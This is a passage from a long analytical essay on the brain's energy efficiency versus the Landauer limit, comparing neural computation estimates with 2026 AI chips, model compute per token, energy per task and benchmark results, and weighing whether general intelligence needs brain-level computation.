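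Byrnes's argument is about metal, and signals travel much more slowly in nerve fibres. A millisecond spike travelling at 1 metre per second is about a millimetre long, so the voltage does vary along a long fibre. But that millimetre contains a million of Cannell's tiles, all taking part in the same spike, so the number of tiles is no reason to count a million bits.

The comparison with the Landauer bound depends heavily on the tile size, the length of fibre counted as moving one bit. Merkle's figure for a signal's jump along an insulated fibre is 5×10^-15 joules. Cannell notes that, spread over a jump of about a millimetre, this is only about twice the bound per nanometre. If the whole jump moves one bit, it is 1.7 million times the bound.

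In July 2023 Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr each won a $150 prize, and Cannell paid part of the money. The organiser, who claimed no expertise in the subject, chose them for contributing new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. But the organiser, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, had become much more sceptical of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid. The cable calculation is better evidence than the prize because anyone can check it.

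### Two papers that find the brain near the limit

*Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) starts from a conventional estimate of the energy a neuron uses per bit. To fire, a neuron must raise its voltage from about −66 to −50 millivolts, which takes about 2.7×10^-13 joules. If the timing of each spike conveys 6 bits, as the paper assumes, the neuron uses more than 10 million times the physical limit of kT ln 2 per bit. Including the energy spent counteracting inhibitory signals and leaks raises this to more than a billion times the limit.

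They then look for a part of the process that comes closer to the limit. About 5,000 incoming signals push the neuron through those 16 millivolts, so each contributes about 3 microvolts on average. Random thermal motion makes the voltage fluctuate by about 4 microvolts, so an average signal is about as small as the noise by the time it reaches the place where spikes begin. But 3 microvolts is what remains after inhibition has cancelled most of the signal. By their own figures, about 25 signals would be enough to make an uninhibited neuron fire, each contributing more than 600 microvolts.

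Their other candidate is even smaller. A spike begins when enough sodium channels open, and each channel opens when charged parts of the protein move across the membrane. The last such movement before the spike takes about 2.1×10^-20 joules. Levy and colleagues give this as 5.6 times kT ln 2, but it is closer to 7 times. They suggest that this event could account for most of the spike's 6 bits, in which case the neuron would use about kT ln 2 per bit.

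The paper gets this result by crediting nearly all of the information in the spike to its final step and leaving out the energy of everything that determined when that step would happen. Counting the charge that moves in all the channels needed to reach the threshold already raises the figure to about 900 times the bound. The paper states this openly and classes nearly all of the energy from incoming signals as communication. It makes a reasonable case that one molecular step in a neuron operates near the thermal limit, but a brain needs the other steps too.

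Ma and Guo's claim about the whole brain in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* depends on a very high operation count. In their model, small groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of spikes. They estimate how much the whole brain could store this way, then convert that capacity into operations by assuming that the brain processes all of it during each repetition. Their highest capacity estimate, 7.48×10^18 bytes, leads to the operation count in the table and a minimum power of 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts they attribute to computing and communication.

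They also give a conservative estimate of the capacity, which is about 900 times smaller. With that estimate, the same formula would put the brain's power at more than 1,000 times the Landauer limit instead of 1.26 times.

As a check, Ma and Guo count operations from spikes and get as many as 1.72×10^18 per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is 20 million synaptic events per neuron every second. With Lennie's 17,500 synapses per neuron, each synapse would have to receive more than 1,000 spikes per second, but Lennie's energy budget allows an average of about 0.16. The spike count therefore can't support the storage estimate.

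The close match with the Landauer limit, which Ma and Guo take as evidence for their model, depends on choosing the highest capacity and 128 erasures per operation. At 10^15 operations per second, with everything else unchanged, the brain would use about 8,000 times the limit.

### How precise a synapse needs to be

Cannell and his critics agree that neurons use far more than kT ln 2 per signal. Cannell and DaemonicSigil also agree that an ideal reversible computer could do the brain's work on much less power, and that current devices need about 1 electronvolt per reliable bit because they lose all the energy that holds a bit when they erase it. Cannell and his critics still disagree about how much more energy-efficient than the brain an irreversible machine could be.

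The answer depends heavily on precision, because each additional bit takes four times as many charge carriers. By the square-root rule, Cannell's 8 bits take about 65,000 carriers. The 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse's strength would take about 700, which would lower Cannell's minimum for the synapses about a hundredfold. Cannell recognises that many synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones dominate the average because they use much more energy.

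Individual signals seem to be much less precise than 8 bits. The energy budgets assume that half to three-quarters of synapses fail to respond to a given spike. A synapse that responds at random to half of its spikes can't multiply each one with 8-bit precision. Its response would have to be averaged over about 65,000 spikes to be that precise, which would take a day and a half at Cannell's rate of one spike every two seconds. Eight bits might describe how finely the brain can set a synapse's strength, but not how precisely the synapse responds to each spike. Cannell's minimum for the synapses is therefore probably much too high.

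Cannell's minimum for the wires also looks high, even accepting the loss he assumes per nanometre. At Lennie's firing rate, an average of 10 bits per second would require each spike to carry about 60 bits, ten times what Levy and colleagues assume. With 6 bits per spike, the minimum would be about 0.1 watts instead of 1. Lower minimums put the brain further from the conventional limit, so a gap of two or three orders of magnitude seems more likely than the one he estimates.

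Experiments on precision could narrow this range. Underfed mice save energy by seeing less precisely, which suggests that at least some of the ions contribute to precision. But by the square-root rule, a synapse with 29% fewer carriers, roughly the saving in those mice, would lose only a quarter of a bit. A stronger test would reduce the current at each synapse by much more and measure how well the animal still performs. If it could lose 90% of the current with little effect on difficult tasks, most of the ions would be redundant, which would favor Yudkowsky's view of them. A sharp fall in performance would support Cannell.

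To measure how far the brain is from the Landauer bound, researchers would need to record the spikes arriving at thousands of a neuron's synapses and the spikes it sends out, then calculate how much of the incoming information the neuron discards. That would replace the assumption of one erasure per operation with a measured number, at least for one kind of cell.

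## How current chips and AI models compare with the brain

Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs. If matching the brain takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a computer that did it on 20 watts would need an efficiency between 5×10^11 and 5×10^15 FLOP per joule. The newest chips fall within that range, according to their makers' published specifications. AI models running on such chips also provide a partial test of whether a machine could do what the brain does with no more operations than these estimates.

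### The chips of 2026

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Their speed depends heavily on how many bits store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but processing them takes much smaller circuits and moves less data. AI models still work well at low precision, so chip makers have concentrated on it.

The table gives peak speeds for two of the newest GPUs, NVIDIA's Rubin and the MI455X, which AMD released in July 2026.

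| Number format | Rubin, FLOP/s | MI455X, FLOP/s | Rubin, FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3.5×10^16 | 4.0×10^16 | 1.4×10^13 |
| 8-bit | 1.8×10^16 | 2.0×10^16 | 7×10^12 |
| 16-bit | 4×10^15 | 5×10^15 | 1.6×10^12 |
| 32-bit | 1.3×10^14 | 3.2×10^14 | 5×10^10 |
| 64-bit | 3.3×10^13 | 5×10^12 | 1.3×10^10 |

The last column uses 2,500 watts per GPU, based on NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site. This is higher than the 1,800 watts in NVIDIA's performance projections because it includes the ordinary processors, networking and cooling that a GPU needs. NVIDIA also advertises a higher 4-bit speed of 5×10^16 FLOP/s, but this applies only when the chip can skip some of the zeros in a model's numbers.

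AMD has not disclosed how much power the MI455X uses. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), a full rack draws more than 245 kilowatts. AMD gives the rack's total memory as 31 terabytes, enough for 72 of these GPUs, so each GPU accounts for at least 3.4 kilowatts of the rack's power. At that power, the GPU's 8-bit efficiency is at most about 6×10^12 FLOP per joule, close to Rubin's.

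Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough to model synapses, so eight bits is a reasonable format for the comparison. At that precision, Rubin's peak efficiency is 14 times the bottom of the brain's range, a seventh of the middle figure of 5×10^13, and about 1/700 of the top.

No chip runs at its peak for long, because its arithmetic units spend much of their time idle until data arrives. Sharma's realistic figure for 2026, 10^12 FLOP per joule, is about a seventh of Rubin's 8-bit peak. It is twice the bottom of the brain's range, a fiftieth of the middle, and 1/5,000 of the top.

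Overheads outside the chip matter less. In Bahi's *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, AI chips account for 58% of the energy Google uses to answer a prompt, so the total is about 1.7 times what the chips use. Cooling and power conversion are a small part of this overhead, adding between 9% and 27% in the estimates Bahi collected.

Counting the whole person's 100 watts instead of the brain's 20 would narrow the gap. A computer that did 10^15 FLOP/s on 100 watts would have to do 10^13 FLOP per joule, only slightly more than Rubin's 8-bit peak.

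### Why memory matters

A GPU stores a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, in memory chips beside the processor and has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. Suppose a model uses 100 billion one-byte parameters to produce each small piece of text. Rubin's memory can deliver about 20 terabytes per second, enough to read all those parameters about 200 times a second. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per read, so the chip runs at about 4×10^13 FLOP/s, or about 0.2% of its 8-bit peak.

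Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that each parameter fetched from memory is used for all of them. By the same arithmetic, Rubin would need more than 400 simultaneous users to keep its 8-bit circuits busy. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that a data-centre GPU produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule when it handled 64 queries together as when it handled them one at a time.

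A synapse both stores its strength and applies it to incoming signals, so the brain doesn't have to fetch connection strengths from a separate memory as a GPU does. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculated how much energy a brain-sized network would use if it worked the way a GPU does. The distance between a large GPU and its memory is about 3 centimetres. Moving every connection strength that far would take almost 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has roughly 10,000 times fewer neurons than connections.

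Cannell's figure of 300 kilowatts assumes that the machine fetches every connection 100 times a second. If each connection receives only 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a machine that fetched connections only when spikes arrived would need 0.3 to 3 kilowatts. That is still much more than the brain's 20 watts, and current GPUs are poor at fetching scattered data like this.

Memory capacity is a separate problem. Cannell estimated that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold one. The gap remains in 2026. A Rubin GPU can do enough 8-bit arithmetic for 17 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would fill about 350 to 3,500 Rubin GPUs.

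Arithmetic has also improved faster than memory capacity. Rubin does about 40 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100 in Carlsmith's calculations but has only nine times the memory. AMD's MI455X is four times as fast as its predecessor at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but has only 50% more memory. ServeTheHome attributes this to slow progress in packing more data into memory chips. Designers can choose a different balance. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running trained models, has as much memory as Rubin but less than a third of its 4-bit speed, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026).

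The memory gap matters less if the machine runs many minds at once. Running a single mind on the 350 GPUs needed to hold 10^14 synapses would take nearly 900 kilowatts, more than 40,000 times the brain's power. But the same GPUs can do enough arithmetic to run about 6,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. If the copies shared one set of parameters and kept the chips busy, each would use about 140 watts.

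AI companies already use the same parameters to serve many users, whereas every human brain has its own synapses. Machines would lose some of this advantage if each one learned continually from its own experience, because each would have to store at least its changes to the shared parameters. A large data centre may therefore be able to run very many copies of one mind but far fewer minds that differ as much as people do.

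### A million times less efficient?

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, point out that the brain uses over a million times less power than the world's largest supercomputer. Other writers use this comparison to claim that computers are a million times less efficient. The usual example is Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which performs about 10^18 FLOP/s on about 20 megawatts.

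Frontier does draw about a million times as much power as the brain, but this makes the brain a million times more efficient only if the two do the same amount of work. Frontier performs 5×10^10 FLOP per joule. For a 20-watt brain to be a million times more efficient, matching it would have to take 10^18 FLOP/s, which is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

The comparison also depends on the number format. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for tasks like simulating the climate, but imitating a synapse does not require that precision. Rubin, a newer chip built for AI, is about a quarter as efficient as Frontier when it uses its standard 64-bit circuits. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin's peak efficiency is 140 times Frontier's 64-bit figure.

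The next table shows how many times more efficient the brain would be under different assumptions. A number below 1 means the computer is more efficient.

| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | Frontier, 64-bit | Realistic AI hardware (Sharma) | Rubin, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 10^15 | 1,000 | 50 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 700 |
| 10^18 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 7,000 |

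Combining Carlsmith's central estimate with Sharma's efficiency figure gives a factor of 50, which seems the best single figure for AI hardware in 2026. It could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, almost entirely because the brain's side of the comparison is so uncertain.

Some claimed gaps are much larger than a million-fold. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation by Stiefel and Coggan (2023) that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That calculation started from the energy used by the Blue Brain Project, which simulated mouse brain circuits in great biological detail. It therefore estimates the energy needed to emulate the brain, or copy its internal workings, rather than to match what the brain can do.

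### How much computation a model uses

Large language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs, for each active parameter. A model with 10^11 active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^11 FLOPs per token. At 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone speaks, it uses about 2×10^13 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

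Many models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to a few of the network's many specialised parts and so uses only some of the parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested one such model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025. It has 120 billion parameters, of which at most 20 billion are active at a time. At 100 tokens a second, it needs no more than 4×10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of the brain's range.

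Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from 2026, has a trillion parameters. If all of them were active for every token, it would need 2×10^14 FLOP/s to generate 100 tokens per second. It actually needs much less because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The companies with the strongest models don't publish how large those models are, but at 100 tokens a second, a model would need 5 trillion active parameters to reach the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and 500 trillion to reach the estimate of 10^17. The largest model in NVIDIA's projections for running AI on Rubin has 2 trillion parameters in total. So a single copy of even a very large model probably runs on less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

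Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The extra tokens raise the total computation for a task without raising the rate of computation much. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short questions that most people find easy. At high reasoning settings, the average number of reasoning tokens ranged from 204 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to more than 13,000 for one of Google's models, although companies count tokens differently.

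Generating ten thousand tokens with a model that has 10^11 active parameters takes 2×10^15 FLOPs. A person typically spent about a minute on one of these questions. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, that minute took 6×10^16 FLOPs, or 30 times as many. A model's long reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily take more computation than a person's thinking, even when the model uses many more tokens than a person would use words.

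Long contexts raise the compute needed per token, because a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) analysed ten weeks of an engineer's work with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. In a typical request, the model drew on about 153,000 tokens of earlier text to write 389 new ones. For a model with 60 layers and an internal width of 8,000, comparing each new token with that much text would add about 3×10^11 FLOPs. Added to the 2×10^11 from 10^11 active parameters, that gives 5×10^11 FLOPs per token, or 5×10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second.

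The effect on energy may be much larger than the effect on arithmetic, because the chip must fetch its stored data on all the earlier text for every new token. In Vartziotis and colleagues' model of energy use, including this rereading raises the energy for the typical request from 0.66 to 11.5 watt-hours.

Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, can also work in teams. Fifty agents at 2×10^13 FLOP/s each would together reach 10^15 FLOP/s. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several arrangements on software tasks and found that teams did not use the least energy in any of 15 combinations of task and hardware. A team was the most accurate on average at finding security flaws, but it used much more energy than simpler arrangements.

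### Energy per finished task

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses one watt-hour every three minutes. The energy an AI system uses for a task can therefore be converted into the amount of human thinking time that would use the same energy.

| Task for the AI system | Energy, watt-hours | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model (Bahi) | 4.7 | 14 minutes |
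| Task delegated to a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 | 7.5 hours |
| One request to Claude Code and the work that follows (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 13 to 330 | 40 minutes to 17 hours |

The model uses less energy than a brain if a person would take longer than the time in the last column. Answering a simple question might take a person a few seconds, or ten minutes if they had to look something up. Counting the whole body's 100 watts instead of only the brain's power divides the times in the column by five, so a coding agent would use as much energy as a person who took 90 minutes.

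The evidence on energy use is best for chat answers. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems agree within a factor of 1.8, and some come from the companies that run the systems. The figure for reasoning models is much less certain. Its ten estimates range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of them come from a single modelling study. The figure for coding agents is based on token counts rather than metered electricity.

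Energy estimates for the ten weeks of Claude Code use differ widely depending on the method. Counting only the tokens the model writes gives about 10 kilowatt-hours, while also counting the earlier text it rereads gives about 250. Rereading accounted for 94.8% of all tokens, so the lower figure is probably too low. But nobody has checked the second method against measured energy for contexts this long. Vartziotis and colleagues applied it to texts about a hundred times longer than those used to validate it.

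A third method gives a result between the other two. *WFDB-x* (2026), an account of software written with AI help, uses energy estimates by Couch (2026), which are based partly on what Anthropic, the maker of Claude, charges for different kinds of tokens. The estimates are 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million tokens of new input and 39 per million tokens reread. At these rates, the usage in the Claude Code records comes to about 63 kilowatt-hours.

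The engineer's brain used about 34 kilowatt-hours over the same ten weeks, including nights and weekends, or 8 if we count only 40 hours a week. So the AI used between a third and seven times as much energy as the engineer's brain. This doesn't show which was more efficient, because the engineer was also working, and nobody knows how long the same software would have taken without the AI.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88% less time, or were about eight and a half times as fast. At that speed, an agent could draw about 170 watts and use no more energy per task than a human brain, or about 850 watts and use no more than a person's whole body. The study didn't measure the agents' power use, and it noted that people might still have to check the agents' work.

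Ability per watt can also be a misleading way to compare people with machines, because it ignores speed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define intelligence per watt as the share of queries a model gets right divided by the power it draws. On a million chat and reasoning queries, this rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. The best combination in 2025, gpt-oss-120b on an Apple chip, answered 71.3% successfully at about 170 watts, counting only the chip. A person who did equally well on 20 watts would score more than eight times higher per watt, even if each answer took an hour. Accuracy per joule accounts for time, and by that measure AI improved 18-fold.

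The energy total should also include failed attempts. *AgentStop* (2026) ran a small coding agent on consumer hardware and found that each task the agent failed used about 3 watt-hours, which is what the brain uses in about nine minutes. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) recommends dividing all the energy a system uses by the number of tasks it gets right. One model in that paper finished every task but got only 76% right, so it used about a third more energy per success than per finished task. The same rule should apply to people, who also make mistakes and start again.

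Humanity's First Exam allows a rough comparison on matched questions. A brain uses a third of a watt-hour in a minute of thinking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 2,951 reasoning tokens per question, which at Couch's rate is almost 6 watt-hours, or about 17 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 tokens, or 0.4 watt-hours at the same rate, close to the brain's figure. Couch did not intend the rate for OpenAI's models, so the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra is especially uncertain.

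On this evidence, the energy AI systems and brains use for the same intellectual task is often within a factor of ten or twenty, and either can use less. AI systems use less on long tasks that they finish quickly, while brains use less on tasks they do at a glance. These figures exclude the energy used to train the model and to raise and educate the person.

### What current models can and cannot do

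The best models of 2026 can do mathematics that people had failed to do for generations. Kelly and colleagues mention a reported formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. They also mention verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions.

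Yet the same kinds of models can miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Humanity's First Exam contains 544 questions of this sort, in groups of four close variants. The researchers wrote questions that would be easy for people and kept only those that at least one model had failed. The models answered without tools such as a calculator or image-analysis software.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, the best score was 92.4%, and the top five averaged 85.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on single tries to 63.0% on this stricter test. When the leading models failed a group of four variants, they got only one variant wrong in most cases, so they could usually solve the problem but didn't do so every time.

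Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged the position or direction of something in an image, or miscounted objects, often by one. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

These failures don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the final questions, which is below the best models' scores on single tries. That figure may overstate human accuracy, because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three out of four people solved. They also didn't ask people to answer 16 times. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were random would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time, though real people's mistakes would probably be less random.

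People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. A model can therefore outscore people on average and still fail at things that almost anyone can do.

More reasoning helps AI models little with visual questions. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its score for consistent answers from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. If the first stage of processing loses a detail of an image, more reasoning may not recover it.

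Training and design seem to matter more. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% for consistency on visual questions, while its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62.4% and used fewer reasoning tokens on average across the exam. Larger models also don't always score higher. Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, scored higher overall than the company's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

### How far the models test the third premise

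The third premise is that a machine could do what the brain does with no more operations than are estimated for the brain. Current models provide more direct evidence for this than any calculation from synapses because they perform the tasks. They show that much human intellectual work takes less than 10^15 FLOP/s. The evidence is strongest for models whose size is public. For example, gpt-oss-120b, running on at most 4×10^12 FLOP/s, can answer most of the chat and reasoning questions in a very large sample.

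The strongest models probably also run below 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, but that depends on their size, which is undisclosed. The mathematical results are weaker evidence about running compute because many copies may have worked on them for a long time, though human mathematicians also spend years on such problems. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a mathematician's brain would perform about 7×10^21 FLOPs in a working year of 2,000 hours, enough for a model with 10^11 active parameters to write 36 billion tokens. An AI system could therefore use billions of tokens on a proof and still need less computation than the mathematician's brain does in that year.

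Carlsmith's standard is stricter because it requires a computer to perform every cognitive task that a human brain can. No current model clearly meets it. Most language models also don't do some of the things the brain uses its operations for, such as controlling a body, so comparing a whole brain with a model that only reads and writes makes the model look more efficient than it is.

The remaining failures could mean that the models are too small, or that they have enough computation but haven't learned to use it well. The visual results favour the second explanation, because scores rose sharply between versions but hardly changed with more reasoning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could have made Claude Fable 5.2 larger than its predecessor.

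A cleaner test would fix the compute used to run a model, at 10^15 FLOP/s for example, and track which human tasks models still can't do as training improves. If the list kept shrinking, the case that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough would become very strong. If only much larger models could do some tasks, those tasks would need more. Given what current models can do, it seems unlikely that human-level work at a computer needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, and 10^15 seems more likely to be enough than it did when Carlsmith wrote in 2020.

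## Whether general intelligence needs as much computation as the brain uses

Current AI models do much human intellectual work with less computation than most estimates for the brain, but no model clearly does everything a person can. The brain is still the only sure example of human-level general intelligence, and people use it to support three different claims:

- The brain's computation is sufficient. With the right software, a machine that performed as many operations could be as intelligent.
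- The brain's computation is necessary. No machine could be as intelligent with far fewer operations.
- An equally good design is findable. People can discover a program that achieves as much with about that many operations.

The brain's existence supports only the claim that the amount of computation it uses is sufficient for general intelligence, and even that depends on how efficiently a machine can reproduce what the brain does. Like the steel bridge in Carlsmith's comparison, the brain is made of different material from what the builder has. The overhead is the number of machine operations needed for each useful operation in the brain. If that number were a million, matching 10^15 useful brain operations per second would take 10^21 machine operations per second.

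### How large the overhead might be

Software that imitates old game consoles shows how much overhead depends on accuracy. In a later addition to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes programs that let a PC imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games well enough, with small errors. A programmer later struggled to make a perfect imitation run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC. Judging by clock speed, the overhead was a factor of about 8 for a good imitation and 1,000 for a perfect one.

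Matching the brain's abilities is more like getting a game console's games to run on another machine than like copying the console itself. But people imitating a console can tell at once whether a game still works, while neuroscientists often can't tell which details of a neuron they can leave out.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could leave out enough of what the brain does. They argue against substrate independence, the idea that thinking doesn't depend on any particular physical material. Thagard (2022) argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that processing information takes energy and that the amount depends on the material. A silicon machine might therefore be able to carry out the brain's computation in principle but need too much energy to do so in practice. Thagard cites an estimate that a neural network the size of the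 human brain would need half a gigawatt to run on conventional computers.

That figure reflects particular machines and methods. At the efficiency Sharma gives for AI hardware in 2026, half a gigawatt would supply 5×10^20 FLOP/s, or 5,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Thagard's argument is mainly about energy per operation. Even if silicon used a thousand times as much energy per operation as neurons, a machine could still match the brain without performing more operations. Thagard accepts that the argument doesn't make AI impossible.

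A newer objection does concern the number of operations. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, asks whether any description of the brain is both simple enough to run on a very different material with available resources and detailed enough to account for all the brain's known cognitive abilities. Artificial neural networks are simple enough but leave out the brain's chemistry. A description of every molecule might be detailed enough, but no computer could run it.

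Chirimuuta argues that because neurons use a lot of energy, evolution probably used every physical property of the cell that could carry information, including the shapes of its proteins. Similarly, someone signaling with an arm can send one bit using two positions, up and down, but much more using many different angles. A description of the brain that left those cellular properties out would then lose part of what the brain computes. *Is the mind a program?* similarly argues that evolution builds new mechanisms from existing processes, so the brain has no clear boundary between software and hardware.

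This is a good reason to expect that copying a brain would take a lot of computation, but a weaker reason to expect that matching its abilities would. Noise limits how many states a signal can have, as Chirimuuta acknowledges. If a synapse's strength holds about 4.7 bits, a computer can store it in one byte. Protein shapes determine how fast reactions go, but a program may need only the resulting rates. Much of the chemistry is also slow. If ten chemical signals mattered at each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each signal took 10 FLOPs to update once a second, the total would be 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still within Carlsmith's range. A hundred signals updated a hundred times a second would take a thousand times more. The chemistry is therefore a serious problem only if many signals matter and they change quickly.

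Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail matters. Chirimuuta cites work by Arkhipov and colleagues (2018) in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. More importantly, a machine can have the brain's abilities without modeling the brain. AI models already write, reason and prove theorems without any of the brain's chemistry. The objection is strongest for abilities they still lack. Chirimuuta points out that artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals, whose learning depends on chemical processes that the networks omit.

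### What evolution could not try

If the brain's computation is sufficient, much less might still be enough, because evolution worked under restrictions that engineers don't have.

Brains have to fit inside a head and run on food, which is a reason to expect the brain to be efficient for what it is made of. But these limits also ruled out fast designs. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine working about a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts.

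A step of processing in the brain takes around 10 milliseconds, so the brain can do only about a hundred steps in sequence each second. Some of the methods that need the least computation take many sequential steps. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 20 comparisons in sequence. Comparing all the entries at once takes a single step but a million comparisons. Because neurons are slow, an animal that has to react quickly, for example to a predator, often has to use the second kind of method. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a way of coping with slow signals.

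The genome is also small, at roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the strengths of 10^14 synapses, so each brain has to learn most of them. Byrnes notes that hundreds of thousands of small patches of visual cortex, each covering a different part of the scene, probably have to learn separately to detect edges. An artificial network can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere. That saves a lot of memory, but the network still has to do the arithmetic at every point in the image.

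Evolution also could not start again with a clean design. Sandberg points out that organisms must build themselves from the inside, out of cells with a particular metabolism. Computers can directly do some useful calculations that need information from all over a network at once, such as inverting a matrix. Neurons can't do these directly because each one can respond only to what reaches it.

Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain would perform 3.6×10^18 operations in that hour, while a good sorting program needs about 10^4 comparisons. The brain uses far more operations because each item passes through general systems for seeing, remembering and deciding. Sandberg has no doubt that someone could wire neurons together to sort quickly, but human thinking doesn't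 work at the level of individual neurons.

Sorting long lists is an extreme case, since the brain didn't evolve to do it. Cannell makes an exception for such tasks in *Brain Efficiency*, where he says there is quite a strong case that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers. But science, engineering and law are also too recent for the brain to have evolved for them. How much computation they need depends partly on whether they are more like sorting or seeing.

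Paul Christiano raised this question in 2018, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. Chess turned out to need very little computation, although people once thought it drew on all of a player's intelligence. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but says it is unclear how much better. A mind designed for science might conceivably outdo people at it, even if it were no smarter than a crow.

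### Byrnes's gaming PC

Byrnes gives a specific estimate. He asks how much computation it would take to run an AI as good at inventing science as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after people learn how to build one. He is 75% confident that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run it at human speed. The argument adapts Carlsmith's count of synaptic events:

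1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^14 events per second.
2. One FLOP per event is enough. Byrnes cites a model in which the branches of a neuron mostly perform simple logical operations, such as AND and OR.
3. The total is therefore at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 can do 8.3×10^13.
4. A program that used the brain's learning method directly, without simulating neurons, might need only a hundredth of this.

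To explain the last step, Byrnes compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. The simulation gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude more computation. Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. Without it, the estimate is at the low end of Carlsmith's range, so the evidence that general intelligence needs less computation than the brain uses is mostly this analogy.

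Other guesses differ enormously. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky as saying that human ingenuity might eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that human-level AGI would need 3×10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit.

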